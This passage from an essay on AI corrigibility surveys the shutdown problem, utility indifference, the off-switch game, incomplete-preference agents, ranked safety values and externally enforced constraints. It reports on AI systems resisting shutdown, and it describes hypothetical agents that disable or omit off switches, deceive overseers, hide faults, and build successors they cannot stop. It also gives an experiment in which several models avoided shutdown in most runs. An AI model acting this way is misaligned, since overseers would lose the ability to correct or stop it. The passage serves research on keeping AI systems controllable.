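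If the measure separated the groups better, the gate could accept many more safe changes at the same level of risk. With a difference of three standard deviations between the groups, it could accept about 40,000 safe changes in a million. Scrivens also tried a verifier on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. The verifier accepts only changes too small to push the model's behaviour past a safety margin. It accepted about 35 per cent of the safe changes and no unsafe ones, but this relied on an estimate of how strongly the changes could affect behaviour.

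The worst case matters more as proposers get better at predicting the gate. A test that was not used to select changes still gives useful evidence about today's systems. But a much more capable proposer might work out what the test was likely to contain, and a good result would then be weaker evidence.

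## Can a constraint outlast the power to remove it?

A system may leave a constraint in place because it wants to keep it, or only because it cannot yet remove it. Both motives can produce the same behavior for years, until the system becomes more capable. Suppose a rule deprives a system of 20 units of value a year, and removing it would take effort worth 500 units. A system that expects to run for ten more years would leave the rule alone, because removing it would gain only 200 units. A successor that could remove it with effort worth 50 units would have reason to do so. A successor that valued the rule for its own sake would use its extra ability to protect it.

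*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) considers three ways a superintelligence could remain under a constraint people had placed on it. It might be unable to escape, but then it would hardly be a superintelligence. Its architecture might make escape impossible at any level of ability, but nobody has demonstrated such an architecture. Or it might value accepting the constraint, which leaves designers with the original problem of giving a machine the right values. The paper adds that a capable agent might reason its way to accepting correction because people's trust is useful to it. That motive would weaken as the agent came to need people less.

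In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues consider it unwise to build a system that would resist its makers if it could. They compare this to adding a cooling element to counteract the heating coil in a toaster that burns bread. They think it would be better to build an agent that had no reason to resist.

### What corrigibility requires

Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it meets at least these requirements:

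- It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off.
- It does not manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least reports the fault.
- It preserves their ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it rewrites itself or builds other systems.

A corrigible agent may therefore build only corrigible successors. Omohundro argues that most goals give an agent a motive to avoid correction and shutdown. Penalties for deception, or for building agents without off switches, do not remove this motive. The agent would still gain by misleading people, so it would have a reason to look for ways to mislead them that the penalties do not cover.

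Soares and colleagues studied a simplified version of the problem, in which an imaginary agent has a shutdown button and two utility functions. U_N scores its normal work, and U_S scores how well it shuts down. They wanted to combine these into one function that would make the agent shut down when someone pressed the button, without giving it a reason to prevent or cause a press. The function also had to make the agent build only successors that obey the button, and otherwise pursue U_N. They knew of no function that did all of this.

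### Making shutdown worth as much as continuing

The obvious combination uses U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if someone does. Suppose the agent's work is worth 100, shutting down is worth 10, and the chance of a press is 40 per cent. Leaving the button alone is worth 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 10 = 64. Disabling it reduces the value of the work to 95, which is still more than 64, so the agent disables it. If shutting down were worth 200 instead, the agent would want someone to press the button and might behave alarmingly to bring that about.

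Utility indifference, a technique that Stuart Armstrong proposed, adds a correction to the shutdown score so that both cases are worth the same. For each action a, the correction is

f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed, a] − E[U_S | pressed, a],

where E stands for the expected value. In the example, f is 100 − 10 = 90, so shutting down is now worth 10 + 90 = 100. Leaving the button alone is worth 100 whether or not anyone presses it, and disabling it is still worth only 95. The agent leaves it alone. If someone does press it, the agent shuts down properly, because adding 90 to every way of shutting down does not change which way is best.

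Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes the aim of this research as an AI that wants to keep its off switch even when it can modify itself. The correction does not achieve that. Suppose the agent is about to build a successor, and giving the successor a working off switch takes 1 unit of work. If someone presses the button and the successor keeps going, the shutdown score is −1,000.

| Successor | Value if nobody presses | Shutdown score if someone presses | Correction | Total if someone presses |
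|---|---|---|---|---|
| With an off switch | 99 | 10 | 89 | 99 |
| Without one | 100 | −1,000 | 1,100 | 100 |

The agent builds the successor without a switch, because 100 is more than 99 in both cases. However bad the failure to shut down would be, the correction grows to offset it. Soares and colleagues prove that such an agent will not give up even the smallest amount of ordinary value to preserve its shutdown behaviour. If keeping the switch required no sacrifice, the agent would have no preference either way. The same reasoning applies to maintaining its own button and to keeping the shutdown code when it rewrites itself. The theorem that a realistic agent preserves its goals does not prevent this, because losing the switch does no harm by this agent's own goals.

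The agent also plans as if nobody will ever press the button, which can lead it to press the button itself. Suppose it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Just watching the toss is worth 5 on average. But if the agent builds a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads. The value given no press is then 10, and the compensation makes a press worth 10 as well, so the agent builds the arm. Soares and colleagues suggest that a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might fix this problem. They think the failure to preserve the switch will be harder to fix, because the compensation that causes it is central to the method. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* stresses that all these results follow from ordinary expected utility maximization, not from anything specific to shutdown.

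Later work has clarified when indifference succeeds. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a cruder version that sets the compensation only once the agent reaches a state where shutdown is possible. Such an agent may still gain by avoiding that state or by turning itself into an agent without a shutdown button. *Human Control* (2023) proves that indifference works under several assumptions, including that the agent will still be able to obey a shutdown order, and to stop any agents it has built, however it behaved earlier. If the agent builds successors, that last assumption already includes most of what needs to be shown.

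*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) describes a more elaborate design with an added penalty term, and reports that this design gives the agent a reason to pass its shutdown behaviour on to successors. The result depends on people building the agent with physical safeguards, and on an environment where the agent can avoid triggering the penalty.

### Deferring because people may know better

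An indifferent agent gets no benefit from its off switch. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) looks for a reason an agent might want one. Its robot tries to do what a person wants but is unsure what that is. The robot can carry out its plan at once or propose it to the person, who then approves it or switches the robot off. The robot can also switch itself off, which is worth 0.

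Suppose the robot thinks the plan has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. If the person always decides correctly, proposing the plan is worth 6 on average, because the person will stop it whenever it would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a perfectly rational person, waiting for approval is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad.

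This motive weakens as the robot becomes more certain that its plan is good. At 99 per cent confidence, acting is worth 9.8 and waiting 9.9. If the person also makes the wrong decision 5 per cent of the time, waiting is worth only 9.4, and the robot does better to act without approval. With these payoffs, a robot that favours its plan should wait only if the plan is more likely to be harmful than the person is to misjudge it. People would sometimes want a robot to act without approval, as when a self-driving car is taking a toddler to preschool and the toddler could otherwise switch it off.

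A more capable successor would probably be surer of what people want and better than they are at judging plans. Both changes reduce its reason to defer. That might be acceptable if its certainty were always justified, but Soares and colleagues describe a case where it would not be. Programmers mistakenly tell an agent to maximize people's inner satisfaction and leave it uncertain only about how to do so. The agent would willingly learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging them.

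Designers could keep the robot less certain about the person's wishes than its evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this makes the robot less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of options it has. They also note that in their model the robot can learn about these wishes only from the person's decision about the switch. A robot with other sources of information would have less need to let the person decide.

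Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, thinks the lesson of the game still holds where it matters most. An urgent request to stop is good evidence that carrying on would be catastrophic, so an agent with even moderate concern for people's wishes should comply. Thorstad compares such an agent to a dog that would rather eat something disgusting but drops it when told to. On this view, theorems that predict resistance to shutdown describe what agents prefer before anyone has asked them to stop.

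Experiments give this view partial support. Thorstad discusses a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which 13 models worked through maths problems and were told partway through that the next request would shut them down. The three most capable, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. When the prompt told them to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Newer models have replaced all three, and the task was harmless. Obeying such an instruction also doesn't show that a model would build the same obedience into a successor.

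### Having no preference about how long to run

The theorems behind the shutdown problem assume that an agent's preferences are complete, meaning that any tie between two options breaks as soon as one of them gets slightly better. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes dropping this assumption. People often have incomplete preferences. Someone may prefer mint ice cream with chocolate chips to plain mint, yet have no preference between pistachio and either kind of mint. No set of utilities fits this pattern, because pistachio would need the same utility as both kinds of mint, whose utilities differ.

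Thornley would train an agent to have preferences only between "lives" of the same length, counted in steps until shutdown. The agent would choose at random between lives of different lengths. Suppose such an agent cares only about paper clips and recognises that people want to shut it down after its first step.

| Choice | Chance of early shutdown | Paper clips if shut down early | Paper clips if shut down later | Average |
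|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 90% | 1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Resist | 10% | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximizes the average resists shutdown. Thornley's agent instead compares allowing shutdown with resisting it separately for the case where shutdown comes early and the case where it comes later. Allowing shutdown is better in both cases, because resisting uses effort that could have made a paper clip. The agent behaves as if it could not affect how long it will run, even though it has a goal nobody would want it to have.

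The argument fails when the agent can resist shutdown without giving anything up. For example, it might build its factory on top of the only shutdown button because that is the most convenient site. Thornley considers such accidents manageable if people have several ways to shut the agent down.

*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen et al., 2026) tests a training method on two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The method lowers an agent's reward when it keeps choosing to run for the same length of time before shutdown. The trained models then faced a kind of problem that the training had not included. In one example, a model is drafting a speech for a mayor. It has a 60 per cent chance of an early shutdown, with a score of 4, and a 40 per cent chance of a later one, with a score of 9. It can spend effort to change the chances to 30 and 70 per cent, but this lowers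 the scores to 3 and 8. Its average score would rise from 6 to 6.5, so a model that cared only about the average would spend the effort.

*Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports that training roughly halved the average probability of paying. Qwen's fell from 0.62 to 0.30, and Llama's fell from 0.42 to 0.23. Paying was the more likely choice on more than half of the prompts before training and on at most 1 per cent afterwards. The effect is large, but the theory requires a probability of zero. The models also only picked options from a list and did not have to carry them out.

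Thorstad objects that such agents give up too much. An agent of this kind would choose at random between collecting a few coins in a short run and a thousand in a longer one, however large the difference became. People often want an agent to keep working because it is doing something useful.

An agent also might not leave its preferences incomplete. Someone with the ice cream preferences above might swap mint with chips for pistachio, then pistachio for plain mint, and end up worse off than when they started. An agent that foresaw such losses might fill in its missing preferences to prevent them. Thornley replies that it could instead make a plan and stick to it, for example by refusing plain mint after giving up mint with chips. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* proves that a suitable rule for choosing protects such agents from exploitation. These replies address the best-known reason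 for an agent to complete its preferences, but they don't give it a reason to keep them incomplete.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines this approach with the off-switch game. Its AI is uncertain about what a person wants, and the person's preferences about shutdown are independent of their other preferences.

Successors are a harder problem for Thornley's proposal. Suppose an agent that will run for ten steps can build a machine that goes on making paper clips afterwards. The agent runs for ten steps whether or not it builds the machine, so if it counts the later paper clips, it will prefer to build the machine and to make it impossible to stop. Thornley acknowledges that new agents might resist shutdown, but expects that an agent wanting help would copy itself, since copying is easy and the copies would share its neutrality.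 A builder that wanted a different kind of agent would have to solve its own alignment problem, as Salib argues, and people could watch for the attempt. This is a good answer for copies, but a weaker one for a chain of successors, because each system has to differ from its builder to be more capable.

### Whether corrigibility can correct itself

Paul Christiano argued in 2017 that an agent does not have to start out perfectly corrigible. A roughly corrigible agent wants to help its overseers, and they want it to become more corrigible, so it will help them find and fix its remaining faults. By contrast, an agent with a slightly wrong goal will resist having that goal corrected.

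As a simple model, suppose each system in a chain of successors starts with some error, correction removes half of it, and building the next system adds 0.01. An initial error of 0.1 falls to 0.06, 0.04 and 0.03 in the next three systems and eventually levels off at 0.02. Errors therefore need not build up as they do in the model of Tětek and colleagues, provided each system starts close enough to corrigibility for correction to work.

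No one knows how close the agent must start for the process to work. The process corrects only faults that the agent will help to reveal. For example, an agent might have learned to keep its overseers satisfied instead of well informed. It would accept every correction they asked for, but would also have a reason to hide problems that would prompt one. A more capable successor with the same fault would be better at hiding them.

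*The Veto Variable* (2026) restates Christiano's claim in terms of training: rewarding deference and penalizing attempts to avoid shutdown could make corrigibility a stable result. The paper contrasts this with the possibility that training produces agents that protect their own goals from change, and concludes that no existing result settles which is more likely.

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, proposed in 2024 that corrigibility should be an agent's only goal. The agent would do other tasks because the people it answers to had asked for them, not because it valued the results for their own sake. No other goal could then outweigh its willingness to accept correction. Omohundro's argument would also start to work in the designers' favour, because the agent would want its successors to have the same goal.

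The goal is hard to specify exactly and hard to instil. Training might produce a goal that resembles corrigibility in familiar situations but differs from it elsewhere, and the agent would pass that goal on to its successor instead. Soares and colleagues also foresaw that an agent told to preserve its shutdown behaviour above all else might use enormous resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. Harms's agent would need some sense of when its overseers would consider such checking excessive. Since it has no values other than corrigibility, it would also be as dangerous as the people giving it orders.

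### Ranking safety above the task

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives an agent five goals in strict order of priority: deferring to people, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. Unlike utility indifference, this design gives the agent a motive to protect the switch, because the agent loses points whenever it makes the switch less likely to work.

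Weights enforce the order. Suppose the task is worth between −10 and 10 points and deference has a weight of 100. The agent scores +1 on deference for waiting for approval and −1 for acting without it, so acting without approval earns 200 fewer points on deference than waiting and can gain at most 20 on the task. If the other weights meet similar conditions, Nayebi proves that in a single round of an off-switch game, the agent's best policy is always to wait, tell the truth and leave the switch alone. Unlike Hadfield-Menell's robot, it waits even when it is certain and the person is likely to be wrong. Nayebi's agent also avoids a problem found in a 2025 extension of the original game, where giving the person more information could make the robot less willing to wait.

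Nayebi extends the result to several rounds, in which the agent can create other agents and its scores are slightly inaccurate. The theorem limits the probability that the agent ever violates a safety rule, but only under demanding conditions. The safety margin for avoiding irreversible effects is at most that score's weight, α₄, and it must exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of all the weights, where γ is the discount factor and the task's weight counts in proportion to its largest possible score. The three higher weights are each greater than α₄, so the sum is more than 4α₄. The condition can therefore hold only if γ is below 1/9, so the agent must value each step less than a ninth as much as the one before.

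The limit on violations also contains the factor 1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + …, with one term for each round. If γ is 0.1, this factor is 111 for three rounds and more than a billion for ten. The theorem does not cover an agent that plans far ahead, and over ten rounds its limit is too loose to tell us much about a short-sighted one unless the agent's scores are nearly perfect.

The theorem also does not show that the agent would choose to build corrigible successors. Nayebi defines creating an agent so that the new agent receives the same five values, and assumes that designers can enforce this. Without that enforcement, the score for keeping the switch working might still give the agent a reason to pass the values on, but only if its measure of a working switch also covered its successors.

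Nayebi proves that no program can decide in every case whether an agent will ever violate corrigibility after someone changes its values. The proof uses the halting problem, as do the limits on gates. A program can still check an agent's behaviour over a fixed number of steps.

### Constraints held by others

All these designs try to shape what an agent wants, and people may be unable to tell whether a design has succeeded. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) therefore recommends mechanisms that enforce a shutdown or a change of goals without going through the agent's own reasoning. Designers might put such a mechanism in a part of the system that the agent cannot rewrite. This constraint does not depend on the agent wanting it, so a mistake in training the agent's values does not remove it.

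The protected part stays the same, however, while the rest of the system improves. A shutdown routine that covered everything the first system did may not cover a successor that has a different design and runs on other machines. Someone outside the system has to notice the gap and extend the routine, which they can do only while they still understand the system. Whoever maintains the constraint must also keep control of the hardware, the protected code and the right to change that code.

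A large lead can disappear quickly. Suppose the holder starts eight times as capable as the system and improves by 20 per cent a year, while the system doubles its ability every year. The system catches up after about four years. In practice, ability has many dimensions, and the holder need not lead in all of them. A small proof checker can reject false proofs from a much more capable program. But the holder must stay ahead at whatever the constraint depends on, such as securing the hardware or recognising a new successor. People could try to keep up by using their own AI systems, but they would then need to know that those systems would accept correction.
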